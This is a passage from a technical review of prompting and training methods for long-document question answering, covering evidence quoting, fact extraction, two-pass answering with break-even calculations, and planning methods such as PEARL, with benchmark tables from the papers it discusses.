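| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% | 75.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 66.2% | 13.2% |

In one response, Claude Opus 5 recommended low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy. The quote it gave supported taking aspirin but not the starting week. The missing support was usually in the material the model had read. When the judge searched the same sections for additional quotes, the share of Opus 5's claims that were fully supported rose from 37.1% to 85.1%.

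This test measures how well models quote, not whether quoting improves their answers. The models wrote each claim before its quote, and they read selected guideline sections rather than one long text. Long inputs may make quoting harder. In *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025), GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 mostly quoted reliably, except on one test set, where the researchers suggest long inputs as a possible reason.

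Accuracy also depends heavily on the material. In *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026), only 46.9% of GPT-5.4's quotes were verbatim, or 59.4% ignoring punctuation. That test had only ten transcripts, but the rate is so far below 97.4% that anyone relying on quotes should measure it on their own documents.

A quote check takes little work to add. *Literary Evidence Retrieval via Long-Context Language Models* (2025) uses approximate matching, so a real quote doesn't fail because its quotation marks are in a different style. *OpenNovelty* (2026) is a system that assesses whether research is new. It withdraws a judgement that earlier work refutes a claim of novelty if it can't find the quote behind that judgement. These checks catch invented quotes, but the book quote could still pass.

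### How many facts to list

Listing extra facts to make up for missing support gives the model more chances to pick the wrong one. *REFACT* (Jin, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a question about the body of water near the birthplace of the footballer George Mills. Qwen3 correctly found that Mills was born in Deptford, on the south bank of the River Thames. It then considered the Ravensbourne river and Deptford Creek, and changed its answer to Deptford Creek. That answer is plausible, but the reference answer was the Thames.

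Models are poor at distinguishing text that supports a claim from text that is only related to it. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), researchers changed legal citations so that they pointed to the wrong page of the right case. With the basic prompt, the 11 model configurations caught between 36.5% and 60.6% of these errors. GPT-4o caught the most, but it also rejected 34.9% of the correct citations. The models tended to accept a page about the same dispute without checking that it made the precise point cited.

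Jin and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 models to restate a source fact only when a step of the reasoning needs it. The models first learned from responses that a stronger model had written. Reinforcement learning then rewarded their own responses according to

*R* = 0.1 *R*<sub>format</sub> + 0.5 *R*<sub>answer</sub> + 0.1 *R*<sub>trace</sub> + 0.3 *R*<sub>sufficient</sub>

The first two terms reward the right format and a correct answer. *R*<sub>trace</sub> requires every cited fact to come from the annotated evidence. *R*<sub>sufficient</sub> requires a separate model to reach the correct answer from the cited facts alone. A response that cites only one of two necessary facts would satisfy *R*<sub>trace</sub> but not *R*<sub>sufficient</sub>.

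| Measure | Qwen3-4B | With ReFact | Qwen3-8B | With ReFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench, F1 | 53.0 | 55.3 | 56.0 | 58.4 |
| LV-Eval (16,000 to 128,000 tokens), F1 | 37.7 | 41.9 | 44.4 | 49.1 |
| LongBench v2, accuracy | 27.7 | 27.6 | 35.9 | 35.4 |
| Facts restated per response | 25 | 9 | 22 | 7 |
| Match with annotated evidence, F1 | 36.4 | 45.2 | 41.2 | 51.0 |
| Altered facts: answers that follow the text | 51.9 | 69.0 | 48.4 | 65.6 |
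| Altered facts: answers from memory | 17.1 | 11.6 | 20.8 | 13.1 |

F1 measures overlap with the reference and penalises missing and unnecessary material. The last two rows come from single-hop questions in ConFiQA, a test set that changes facts in the source text so that they contradict what a model learned in training. ReFact's largest gains were on these questions. Its gains in ordinary accuracy were modest, and on LongBench v2 its responses were much shorter but no more accurate.

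The match with the annotated evidence improved even though the models restated about a third as many facts. CARE, a rival method that also trains models to restate evidence, restated 32 facts per response with the 4B model and 25 with the 8B. Its LongBench scores, 52.3 and 56.2, were about the same as those of the untrained models. On altered facts, CARE followed the text about as often as ReFact, so a long list may still keep a model faithful to its source. The two methods also differ in their training, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of list length.

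Adding the trace reward to the format and answer rewards lowered the average score in three of four comparisons, by 0.4 to 1 point. Adding the sufficiency reward then raised it in all four, by 0.9 to 1.9 points. The differences are small, but they suggest that real quotes help little unless together they are enough to answer the question. A prompt can ask for the smallest set of facts that is enough, though a model without this training may not be able to identify it.

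### Missed facts and facts that look irrelevant

A model that leaves a fact off its list often goes on as if the text didn't contain it. In one test, Banerjee and colleagues gave models 11 research papers at once and asked questions about one of them. The models called 5 to 7 of the 38 answerable questions (13% to 18%) unanswerable, although the answers were in the input.

Zhang, Srinivasa and colleagues studied why models miss facts, using short puzzles hidden in up to 32,000 tokens of text. In one puzzle, Nancy is 92, Quinn is 77 years younger, and the model must work out Quinn's age. The model found the sentence about Quinn, but responded that Nancy's age was unknown and the answer couldn't be determined.

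The sentence about Quinn is an explicit fact because it shares a name with the question, while Nancy's age is implicit because nothing in the question points to it. As inputs grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, models still recalled 80% to 90% of the explicit facts, but their recall of implicit ones fell sharply. When the researchers asked for Nancy's age directly, retrieval improved by 35%, so the model could find the fact when the question specified it.

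Omitting relevant information is a serious problem for fact-first prompts. Telling the model to retrieve the useful information before reasoning made the omissions worse than under an ordinary step-by-step prompt. For example, a model was asked when the manager who recruited David Beckham was in charge of Manchester United. The relevant passage is about Alex Ferguson, and the model has to connect him with Beckham to recognize that the passage matters. Under the step-by-step prompt, the model gave the dates of an earlier manager, Matt Busby.

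However, when a model doesn't cite a fact, that doesn't always mean it missed the fact. Banerjee and colleagues also planted pairs of sentences that were relevant to the same question. GPT-4o cited the first sentence in 71.3% of cases and the second in 20.9%, while Gemini 3 Flash cited both almost every time. But the second sentence agreed with general knowledge, so GPT-4o may not have needed it to answer.

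Zhang, Srinivasa and colleagues noticed that a model's attention, the weight it gives to each earlier token as it writes, often fell on the implicit fact even when the fact never appeared in the response. Their method, Attrieval, uses this signal. The model first writes step-by-step reasoning of *T* tokens. A program splits the input into short statements and scores each statement *c* by the average attention it received:

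*s*(*c*) = (1 / *T*|*I*<sub>*c*</sub>|) Σ<sub>*t*=1…*T*</sub> Σ<sub>*i*∈*I*<sub>*c*</sub></sub> *A*<sub>*t*,*i*</sub>

Here *I*<sub>*c*</sub> is the set of tokens in the statement, and *A*<sub>*t*,*i*</sub> is the attention from output token *t* to input token *i*, averaged over the last quarter of the model's layers. The program discards statements that receive attention almost all the time, since these are usually uninformative. It then adds the ten highest-scoring statements to the prompt next to the question. The model answers again with the full text still in its input.

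| Model, at 32,000 tokens | Puzzles | MuSiQue | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70 → 81 | 29 → 45 | 68 → 69 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14 → 57 | 18 → 23 | 58 → 59 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28 → 40 | 23 → 18 | 54 → 48 |

With 100 questions per score, Wang's rule requires a difference of up to about 10 points. All three models therefore improved on the puzzles, but only the 8B model clearly improved on MuSiQue, and none clearly improved on HotpotQA. The reasoning also mattered less than the method's design implies. When the researchers replaced it with 150 random words, Llama-3.2-3B's average puzzle score across all lengths still rose from 47% to 65%, compared with 74% with the real reasoning.

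Attrieval needs access to the model's internals and roughly doubles the computation, so it isn't an option for most users of commercial models. A simpler approach is to alternate between listing facts and reasoning, so that each quoted fact can guide the search for the next. ReFact and *LongR* (2026) both train models to do this, and *LongR*'s training prompt has the model quote exact snippets within its reasoning. The instruction alone might help less with a model that hasn't had this training.

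### Questions about the whole document

To answer "At how many meetings did the council lack a quorum?", a model would have to list every meeting. If the council met monthly for ten years, the list would contain 120 attendance records, and errors would compound as in the counting task of Shan and colleagues. A model that gets 1% of the records wrong will get all 120 right only 30% of the time.

String matching can confirm that each listed meeting is in the minutes, but it can't detect a meeting that the model left out. Other questions about the whole document have no natural list of facts. If a reader asks whether the council became more cautious about spending, the answer isn't in any single passage, and a model that starts by collecting quotes may pick the ones that support its initial answer.

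The favourable tests provide little evidence about such questions. Agrawal and colleagues used only questions with short answers in particular passages. Anthropic removed questions that Claude Instant couldn't answer when given only the relevant section, and many of the removed questions involved counting.

Splitting the text makes the search easier. When Agrawal and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo name relevant pages separately in each 10,000-token part of an 80,000-token document, its average score was 81.2%, compared with 73.1% when it searched the whole document at once. Searching in parts took nine calls instead of two, and the model could name up to 40 pages instead of five. A model could list attendance year by year in the same way, but it would still have to read every record correctly.

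## Answering from the extracted facts alone

In two-pass extraction, the model lists the evidence in one call and answers in a second call that contains only the question and the list. For the question about the engineer's birthplace, the second call would contain two sentences from the minutes instead of 60,000 tokens. This removes the distracting text, but the model can't go back for a passage it missed in the first call.

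Two passes therefore suit a model that extracts evidence reliably but answers badly when the long text is in its input, as several models from 2023 and 2024 do. A model that extracts badly does better answering from the full text.

### Losing accuracy with the evidence in hand

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) made the main case for shortening the input. They split short problems into evidence and a question, then put up to 30,000 tokens of filler between the two. The tasks were adding up three of 50 listed variables, GSM8K, MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). The evidence was a single block at the start of the input, where models find it most easily, and for GSM8K it included worked steps towards the answer.

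In a separate run, the model had to recite the evidence and the question, and only exact matches counted. The table shows how many points the scores of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 changed with 30,000 tokens of filler.

| Model and task | Accuracy, no filler | Recitation, essays as filler | Accuracy, essays | Accuracy, blank space | Accuracy, masked filler | Accuracy, blank space before the evidence |
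|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sums | 96.0% | −17.0 | −85.0 | −48.0 | −50.0 | −20.0 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 87.8% | −10.1 | −12.3 | −7.0 | −19.6 | −7.1 |
| Llama, MMLU | 63.2% | 0.0 | −24.2 | −20.2 | −21.1 | −19.4 |
| Llama, HumanEval | 57.3% | −10.8 | −47.6 | −31.7 | −50.0 | −18.3 |
| Mistral, sums | 68.0% | −1.0 | −66.0 | −28.0 | −34.0 | −17.0 |
| Mistral, GSM8K | 70.6% | −10.7 | −34.2 | −30.0 | −15.1 | −7.9 |
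| Mistral, MMLU | 54.1% | −28.9 | −20.3 | −14.0 | −11.8 | −10.1 |
| Mistral, HumanEval | 34.8% | +9.5 | −34.8 | −11.0 | −7.9 | −9.8 |
| **Average change** | | −8.6 | −40.6 | −23.7 | −26.2 | −13.7 |

The last three columns use their own no-filler baselines, which differ from the ones shown by up to 6.4 points.

The clearest result is Llama's on MMLU, where it recited 97% of the problems perfectly with or without the essays, yet its accuracy fell from 63.2% to 39.0% when the essays were added. Mistral could still recite 99% of the lists of variables but got only 2% of the sums right.

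Du and colleagues then tried to remove the distraction. Replacing the essays with blank space roughly halved the average loss in accuracy. When they masked the filler so that the model couldn't attend to it, but kept the question 30,000 tokens after the evidence, accuracy still fell by 26 points. In the last column, the blank space comes first and the evidence is right next to the question, so distance can't explain the average drop of 14 points.

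In one example of these failures, the problem says that x1 is 100, x2 equals x1, and x3 is x2 plus 46. After 25,000 spaces, the model copied all of this correctly and worked out that x2 is 100, but three steps later it wrote that it didn't have the value of x2 and couldn't find x3. This counts against one-pass extraction, since the model had already written the facts side by side at the end of its input.

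"Perfect retrieval" is a little too strong, though. The recitations show that a model could find the evidence when told to, but they came from separate runs, so they don't show that it found the evidence while answering. The MMLU prompt also ended with "The correct option is", so the model couldn't write out the evidence before answering. The recitation prompt did ask for an answer after the recitation, and those answers would have directly tested one-pass extraction, but the published accuracy figures come only from the runs without recitation.

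GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 lost much less than these two small models. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 7 points on GSM8K, 3.1 on HumanEval, 1 on MMLU and nothing on the sums. Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on GSM8K and lost no more than 3.9 on any other task. *Reasoning Shift* finds that, for newer models, added input does little harm on easy problems and the most harm on medium and hard ones.

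### Is length really the cause?

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, disputes what the masking experiment shows. Liu reproduced the loss on MMLU with two other models, which lost 11 and 18 points at 30,000 masked tokens. But Liu also ran a simple retrieval task as a control. Qwen2.5-1.5B had to find a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" among random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. At 32,000 tokens, the model was right 96% to 99% of the time with this filler visible and only 48% to 54% with it masked.

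So masking can do more harm than the text it hides. Liu attributes this to the long gaps that masking creates in the position numbers, which never occur in training. Blank space also lowered the same model's accuracy on MMLU: 4,096 tokens of it reduced accuracy from 59.1% to 36.0%, while the same amount of neutral text reduced it to 57.5%.

That weakens the masked and blank-space columns as evidence about length, but not the essay column, because essays are ordinary visible text. Adding essays lowered Llama's MMLU score by 24 points. Liu didn't test visible filler on MMLU beyond 4,096 tokens and accepts that length may hurt reasoning even where it doesn't hurt retrieval.

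Liu argues that competing text is the real problem in retrieval. When statements in the same form as the evidence replaced the neutral filler, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. However, at 32,000 tokens, about 50 of those statements gave the river a different code, so there was no single right answer for an extraction step to find. In shorter texts, where some inputs had no such contradictions, statements about other objects did little harm.

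*Lost in the Noise* (2026), which uses a setup closer to a real document, finds that reasoning models write more and answer less accurately when the irrelevant passages resemble the question. The minutes about the old bridge would be that kind of passage.

Which explanation is right hardly matters for two-pass extraction, because the second call contains only the extracted evidence, so it is short and has no competing passages unless the first call copied some into the evidence.

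### What the second call gained

Du and colleagues first tested this remedy with Mistral on GSM8K, using essays as filler. The model recited the evidence in one call, then solved the problem from that recitation in a second call.

| Filler (tokens) | Full text | Two passes | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.6% | 76.2% | 5.6 |
| 3,750 | 49.3% | 71.4% | 22.1 |
| 7,500 | 43.4% | 66.7% | 23.3 |
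| 15,000 | 41.6% | 69.1% | 27.5 |
| 26,250 | 35.5% | 66.7% | 31.2 |

The method gained 5.6 points even when there was no filler to remove, so context length accounts for perhaps 25 of the 31.2 points it gained at the longest length. The extraction task was also about as easy as possible, because the evidence was in one block under its own heading.

RULER's question-answering tasks, run with GPT-4o, are a more realistic test. QA1 has questions about single paragraphs from SQuAD, and QA2 has two-hop questions from HotpotQA. In the first call, GPT-4o had to choose the most relevant documents and copy them out in full, which keeps the sentences around each fact.

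| Test | Prompt | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA1 | Full text | 90.4 | 87.2 | 88.8 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 88.2 |
| | Two passes | 92.2 | 89.8 | 89.8 | 88.6 | 88.4 | 88.2 |
| QA2 | Full text | 71.2 | 71.4 | 69.4 | 68.4 | 67.0 | 63.2 |
| | Two passes | 73.2 | 74.0 | 72.8 | 72.4 | 70.6 | 65.4 |

These gains are far smaller. On QA1 they fell to zero at 128,000 tokens. On QA2 they rose from 2 points to 4 at 32,000 tokens, then fell to 2.2. The scores are consistent with 500 questions per test. Under Wang's rule, a gain on a test of that size must be about 4 points, and only the largest gain here reaches that threshold. Still, two passes scored no lower in all twelve comparisons, so a small real gain is likely.

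Du and colleagues left the open models out of the RULER test. They explain that these models failed at extraction and scored below the full-text baseline, and that their paper doesn't aim to fix such failures. The exclusion is reasonable for their purposes, but the failure is still a negative result for anyone choosing a prompt.

### The break-even point

How good does extraction have to be? Call an extract complete if it contains every passage needed to answer the question. Let *r* be the chance that the extract is complete, *s* the accuracy on complete extracts, *g* the accuracy on incomplete ones and *l* the accuracy with the full text. Then

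accuracy of two passes = *r* · *s* + (1 − *r*) · *g*

As long as *s* is larger than *g*, this exceeds *l* when

*r* > (*l* − *g*) / (*s* − *g*)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers 80% of questions correctly from a complete extract and 20% from an incomplete one, by guessing or from memory. If it gets 60% right with the full text, the extract must be complete more than 0.4 / 0.6 = 67% of the time for the model to do better with the extract alone. That threshold falls to 42% if the model gets 45% right with the full text, and rises to 92% if it gets 75% right.

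Multi-hop questions make this harder because one missing passage makes the extract incomplete. Under the same invented figures, the model answers correctly 80% of the time from a complete extract, 20% from an incomplete one and 60% from the full text. If the first call finds each passage 80% of the time, independently, it finds both passages for the engineer's birthplace 64% of the time. Answering from the extract then scores 58%, slightly worse than the full text. If the first call finds each passage 90% of the time, the extract is complete 81% of the time and the score rises to 69%. With four passages to find at 90% each, the extract is complete only 66% of the time and the score is 59%.

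Longer inputs lower both *l* and *r*, while *s* and *g* should hardly change, because the second call never sees the long text. In the example, each 10-point drop in *r* lowers two-pass accuracy by 6 points. As the text grows, two passes therefore improve relative to answering from the full text only if full-text accuracy falls by more than that. GPT-4o's gains on QA2 rose and then fell, as would happen if extraction stayed reliable up to 32,000 tokens and then got worse faster than full-text answering did.

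The padded GSM8K test allows a rough check. If *s* is Mistral's 76.2% accuracy without filler, and an incomplete recitation never leads to a right answer, then at 26,250 tokens two passes needed complete extracts for only 47% of problems to beat the 35.5% scored with the full text. Their actual score of 66.7% implies complete extracts for about 88% of problems. This is close to the 84.6% that Mistral recited perfectly at 30,000 tokens, so the simple model fits well here.

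Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, offers a way to measure most of these terms. The same model answers the same questions with no evidence, with the full text, with passages chosen by a search system, and with only the annotated evidence. Xia then calculates

(*S*<sub>full</sub> − *S*<sub>none</sub>) / (*S*<sub>evidence</sub> − *S*<sub>none</sub>)

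This is the share of the evidence's benefit that the model still gets when the evidence is buried in the full text. If an incomplete extract is no better than no evidence, this share is also the break-even value of *r*. A model that gets 90% of the benefit when reading the full text then needs complete extracts more than 90% of the time for two passes to be worthwhile.

The substitution isn't exact. An incomplete extract may still help the model, or it may mislead it. The annotated evidence may also leave out a neighbouring sentence or an alias that the answer depends on, as Xia points out. The questions with incomplete extracts are probably harder than average, so accuracy on annotated evidence for all questions is only an estimate of *s*.

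Xia found that five open models of 8 to 24 billion parameters answered HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA questions better from the full text than from passages retrieved by a search system. Better search narrowed some of the gaps but did not reverse the result. On synthetic tasks, however, the models did better when they received the evidence in compact form than when it was inside a long input. The retrieved passages came from a search system rather than the model's own first call, but the same condition for shortening the input applies.

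### Two passes on long documents

R&R, the 2024 method from the previous section, still provides the strongest evidence for using two passes on long documents. The model only has to name pages, up to five, and a program copies them into the second prompt, so the model can't alter the quoted text. At 80,000 tokens, GPT-4 Turbo did much better with this method than with a one-call prompt that also asked for the page number.

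Agrawal and colleagues also tested the prompts on shorter documents, with the reminders added to the first call. Averaged over the four test sets, the gain over the one-call prompt was 2.3 points at 20,000 tokens, 12.9 at 40,000 and 18.5 at 80,000. The gain grew because the one-call score fell from 81.6% at 20,000 tokens to 59.3% at 80,000, while the two-call score fell only from 83.9% to 77.9%.

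On the medical abstracts at 80,000 tokens, a second call helped GPT-4 Turbo only when the answer was away from the start and end of the text. The model scored the same with one call or two when the answer was at the very start (100%) or the very end (94%). When the answer was between 20,000 and 70,000 tokens in, it scored 46% to 60% with one call and 94% to 96% with two.

Extraction can also be too narrow. On Natural Questions, retrieval alone lowered Claude 2.1's score at 80,000 tokens from 44.4% to 42.2%. Agrawal and colleagues suspect that the five-page limit caused the drop, because these documents contain many partly relevant pages.

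Researchers often mention ALR² alongside these methods, but its second step keeps the long text. Li, Verga and colleagues write the probability of an answer *y* to a question *q* about a text *c* as

*p*(*y* | *q*, *c*) = Σ<sub>*z*</sub> *p*(*z* | *q*, *c*) · *p*(*y* | *z*, *q*, *c*)

where *z* is the list of retrieved facts. In true two-pass extraction, the last term would be *p*(*y* | *z*, *q*), without *c*. They tested Cohere's Command-R, a model with 35 billion parameters, on inputs of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. The scores are percentages of answers that exactly matched the reference.

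| Method | Long text in the answering step | HotpotQA, average | HotpotQA, 128,000 tokens | SQuAD, average | SQuAD, 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | Yes | 45.9 | 34.3 | 59.4 | 49.6 |
| List relevant sentences first | Yes | 53.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 49.2 |
| Quotes first | Yes | 46.0 | 32.8 | 55.5 | 43.2 |
| System 2 Attention | No | 39.2 | 30.5 | 43.3 | 38.3 |
| Direct answer, after training | Yes | 68.3 | 57.4 | 64.2 | 53.2 |
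| ALR² (trained to list, then answer) | Yes | 76.7 | 75.2 | 72.1 | 71.2 |

System 2 Attention, the only method that dropped the long text, did worst. Its result is a poor test of using two passes, because its prompt asked for the "unbiased" part of the text in a single paragraph. Other researchers had designed that instruction to remove a user's opinions, not to find evidence.

Even a better prompt would probably have failed with this model. When Li, Verga and colleagues prompted it to list the relevant sentences for HotpotQA questions, its lists contained only 34% of the annotated facts. Each question has two to six of these facts, which means few lists can have been complete. Of the sentences it listed, 61% matched nothing in the text, although that figure includes paraphrases as well as invented sentences.

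Training raised the share of facts found to 69% and cut the share of unmatched sentences to 0.3%. The training texts were no longer than 32,000 tokens, yet ALR² kept almost all its HotpotQA accuracy at 128,000 tokens. At that length, the model trained to answer directly scored 11 points below its average. ALR² also gave more correct answers than it can have had complete lists of facts, so it must have answered some questions correctly with incomplete lists. It may have answered some of these correctly because it still had the text, and others from memory or by lucky guesses.

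The results from both groups suggest that whether listing evidence helps depends on how well the model extracts it. *Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) starts from the same hypothesis. It has the model quote passages verbatim and reason only from the quotes, so that the quotes can be evaluated directly during training.

### The same idea on short inputs

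Two other methods have the model extract first and then answer from the extract, but neither has been shown to work on long texts. *Evidence to Generate (E2G)* (Parvez, 2024) used inputs that averaged between 77 and 1,106 tokens. The first call has the model give an answer "with evidence and explanation". The second call repeats the instruction but replaces the text with the evidence from the first.

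On 7,410 HotpotQA questions with about 1,100 tokens of text each, ChatGPT's exact-match score was 43.4% with step-by-step reasoning and 47.1% with E2G. The gain is very unlikely to be due to chance with so many questions. E2G's reported lead with PaLM 2 is 17 points, but the step-by-step score in that comparison comes from an earlier paper.

Much of the benefit seems to come from correcting final answers that don't match the reasoning. Parvez looked at step-by-step responses to 50 HotpotQA questions. In 23% of the wrong answers to "who", "what" and similar questions, the right answer was already in the reasoning. In 75% of the wrong yes-or-no answers, the reasoning supported the opposite answer. A second call can correct such mistakes at any input length, which may be why Mistral gained 5.6 points even when the input had no filler.

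E2G fails mostly when it extracts incomplete evidence or evidence about the wrong thing. When asked who has the most trophies in the Premier League, the model took its evidence from a sentence about the player with the most goals and answered with his name. It also named only some of the three performers when asked who was in the video for "Don't Worry Be Happy".

Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Focused Chain-of-Thought*, tested reasoning models on mathematics problems, most of them a few sentences long. One model call turns the problem into a numbered list of facts and a question, and a second call answers from these without the original wording. The extracts averaged 126 tokens on MATH-500, the hardest of the main test sets. The method aims to shorten reasoning rather than raise accuracy. Qwen3-32B wrote about 2,300 tokens per problem instead of 4,400 and solved just as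 many, by a lenient measure that counts a problem as solved if any of five attempts is right.

Struppek and colleagues isolated the effect of a bad extract by having the same model, Qwen3-14B, solve MATH-500 from extracts written by different models. It solved 98.6% of the problems when GPT-5 mini wrote the extracts and 41.2% when the tiny Qwen3-0.6B did. They suggest having a large model extract the facts and a small one reason from them. This makes sense for a maths problem but less sense for a 60,000-token file, because the large model would still have to read the whole text.

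Even good extractors sometimes dropped an instruction, such as "give the answer as a percentage", and the solver then answered 0.05 instead of 5%. On long documents, it is safer to copy the user's question unchanged into the second call, as Du and colleagues did.

### Keeping the full text available

The simplest protection against an incomplete extract is to include the original text with it. Parvez found that this helped on Natural Questions, where many questions have several answers and the evidence often covered only one. When Struppek and colleagues gave the solver both the original problem and the extract, its score rose by 0.8 points. It wrote 19% more tokens than with the extract alone, but still far fewer than with the original alone. These texts were short, though, and including a 60,000-token file brings back the length and distractions that the second call was meant to avoid.

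*Highlight-Then-Summarize* (2026) deliberately keeps the source available when the model answers questions about long documents. The model first marks relevant spans with their locations and summarises how they fit together. Keeping the source makes the second call longer than answering from the extracted facts alone, but the model may recover information that the first step missed.

Another option is to return to the full text only when the extract looks incomplete. In the invented example with 64% complete extracts, two passes scored 58% and the full text scored 60%. If the model flagged half of the incomplete extracts and got 50% of those questions right from the full text, the total would rise to 64%. The assumed 50% is lower than 60% because these questions may be harder than average. This works only if the model reports missing information instead of guessing, so the second prompt should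 explicitly allow that reply.

Newer models have also raised the full-text score that a two-pass method has to beat. Banerjee and colleagues counted a response as correct only if both the answer and the cited evidence were right. On questions with one passage to find, GPT-5 scored 100% at most lengths and 94% at 1 million characters, roughly 250,000 tokens. On two-hop questions, Gemini 3 Flash scored 93% at that length. If a model answered 97% of questions correctly from complete extracts and 20% from incomplete ones (both figures are invented for illustration), the extract would have to be complete 95% of the time to match a full-text score of 93%.

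Newer models also extract better, so they may well reach that threshold, but they could gain at most 4 points. GPT-4o is the newest model in the long-document tests of true two-pass extraction described here. For current models, two-pass extraction is most worth trying on tasks where the full-text score is still low and the answer depends on a few passages. It is a bad choice for questions about the whole document.

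## Making a plan before answering

A plan turns one question into a series of look-ups, and the model uses each result to determine what to look for next. For the question about the engineer's birthplace, the plan could be "Who was the engineer of the new bridge?" and then "In which city was #1 born?", where #1 stands for the first answer. Once Helen Ostrow's name replaces #1, the second look-up is an ordinary single-fact question.

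The best evidence for planning comes from methods that call the model separately for each step, tested on questions that depend on much of the text. When a model plans and answers in one response, as with the plan-and-solve prompt, it does better than when it lists facts, but the difference is small enough to be chance.

### One response or several calls

Several systems separate the plan from the search for evidence. *APEX-Searcher* (2026) writes sub-questions with placeholders like #1, answers them in order, and keeps a running list of the answers for later steps. *D²Plan* (2026) prompts the model to write two to five sub-questions, each of which may depend only on earlier ones. Both systems search a collection of documents instead of reading one long input, but the same kind of plan works for either.

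When a model plans and answers in a single response to a long input, it can use the text to make its plan and revise the plan partway through, but nothing forces it to follow the plan.

When each step is a separate call, a program puts the first answer into the second question and sends that question to the model with the text, so the model has one narrow thing to look for. This should help, because Zhang, Srinivasa and colleagues found that models retrieved a fact they had missed much more often when the question asked for it directly. But the model has to read the 60,000-token file once per step, and a later call receives the earlier result without any of the doubts about it.

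### PEARL

*PEARL* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the main planning method designed for long documents. The paper is from an earlier period. It used a version of GPT-4 that accepted 8,000 tokens, and its "long" documents were several thousand tokens. The method has three stages.

1. **Mining actions.** GPT-4 read training questions and proposed reusable actions for answering them, such as finding the reason for a character's behaviour. It started from seven actions written by the researchers and ended with 407, too many for its context window. Two rounds of merging reduced them to 81.
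2. **Writing a plan.** GPT-4 received the question, the list of actions and some sample plans, but not the document. It wrote the plan as a short program in which later steps could use earlier results. A simple checker sent badly formed plans back for correction.
3. **Running the plan.** Each step that needed the document was a new call containing the whole text, the action and any earlier results it used.

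Most of the sample plans came from GPT-4 itself. The researchers ran each one and kept it only if it led to the right answer.

One of the test questions asks for Mrs. Jamieson's biggest problem in a story. GPT-4 wrote this plan:

| Step | Action | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | IDENTIFY_ELEMENT | Work out who Mrs. Jamieson is |
| 2 | FIND_ELEMENT | List her problems, using the result of step 1 |
| 3 | FIND_BEST | Choose the biggest problem from that list |
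| 4 | CONCAT | Join the results of steps 1 and 3 |

The test used 1,000 questions from QuALITY, a multiple-choice set about long articles and stories. Human raters had scored how much of the text each question requires, from 1 to 4. The 698 "long-context" questions scored at least 3, and the other 302 scored less. GPT-4 answered without seeing the options, then matched its answer to one of them in a separate call. Human annotators checked 50 answers and agreed with about 83% of the matches.

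| Prompt | Long-context questions | Other questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 64.3 | 79.1 | 68.8 |
| Step-by-step | 65.9 | 77.2 | 69.3 |
| PEARL | 70.9 | 77.8 | 73.0 |
| PEARL, plan written but not run | 67.3 | 77.2 | 70.3 |
| PEARL, sample plans not refined | 67.0 | 78.8 | 70.6 |

By Wang's rule, a gap on 1,000 questions must reach about 2.8 points to be distinguishable from chance. PEARL's overall lead over the step-by-step prompt is 3.7 points, which is above that threshold. Its lead on the long-context questions is 5 points, also above the threshold of about 3.4 for those questions. PEARL's gain over the default prompt was largest, at 10.5 points, on the questions that raters thought needed the most text.

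In one story, a character called Dan Merrol seems to have six wives. The reader later learns that the wives' names came from the memories of people whose brains were used to rebuild his. GPT-4 counted all six names when given the default prompt. With PEARL, it took the later revelation into account and correctly answered that he had one wife.

The ablations give less evidence that the plan itself helps. In the PEARL variant closest to a plan-and-solve prompt, GPT-4 received the plan but answered in one call, and it scored only 1 point above the step-by-step prompt. Running the steps added another 2.7 points, just short of the threshold.

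Separate calls weren't enough on their own either. When the researchers replaced the mined actions with one general action that accepted any instruction, plus the one for joining text, accuracy on the long-context questions dropped to 64%, no better than with the default prompt. A set of 140 actions also did worse than a set of 81. A user who tells a model to make a plan and run it in separate calls is closer to the version with one general action, and so may not get PEARL's main reported gain.

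Sun and colleagues also describe refining the sample plans as critical, but the 2.4-point drop without refinement could be due to chance. Showing GPT-4 the answer options made a bigger difference than any of this. It scored 78.7% on the same 1,000 questions with the options in the prompt and no plan.

PEARL used 4.4 times as many input tokens as the default prompt. The published version, *PEARL* (2024), adds that the researchers had not tested it on weaker models.

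### Templates from solved questions

In *When Thoughts Meet Facts*, Jeong, Jung and colleagues (2025) also prepare reusable steps in advance, but the model uses them in a single response to a much longer input. Each "thought template" is a short guide to one kind of look-up, such as finding who created a work or where a person died, with a description, a list of steps and a worked example.

To build them, a model breaks the solutions to 50 training questions into parts. This gave 133 to 172 templates per test set. The researchers then tried the templates on more training questions and gave each template *t* a score

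*F*(*t*) = Σ<sub>*q*</sub> *f*(*q*)

where *f*(*q*) is the quality of the model's answer to question *q*, and the sum covers only the questions for which the model used that template. For each low-scoring template, another model reads the failures, explains what went wrong, and decides whether to keep, fix, add to or discard it.

One template for finding neighbouring territories, for example, had no instructions for using the result of the previous step. Asked for a city bordering the birthplace of the American football player Erik Jensen, the model answered Oconto Falls. The revised template included instructions to start from the place already found and to check every condition in the question, and the model then correctly answered Green Bay.

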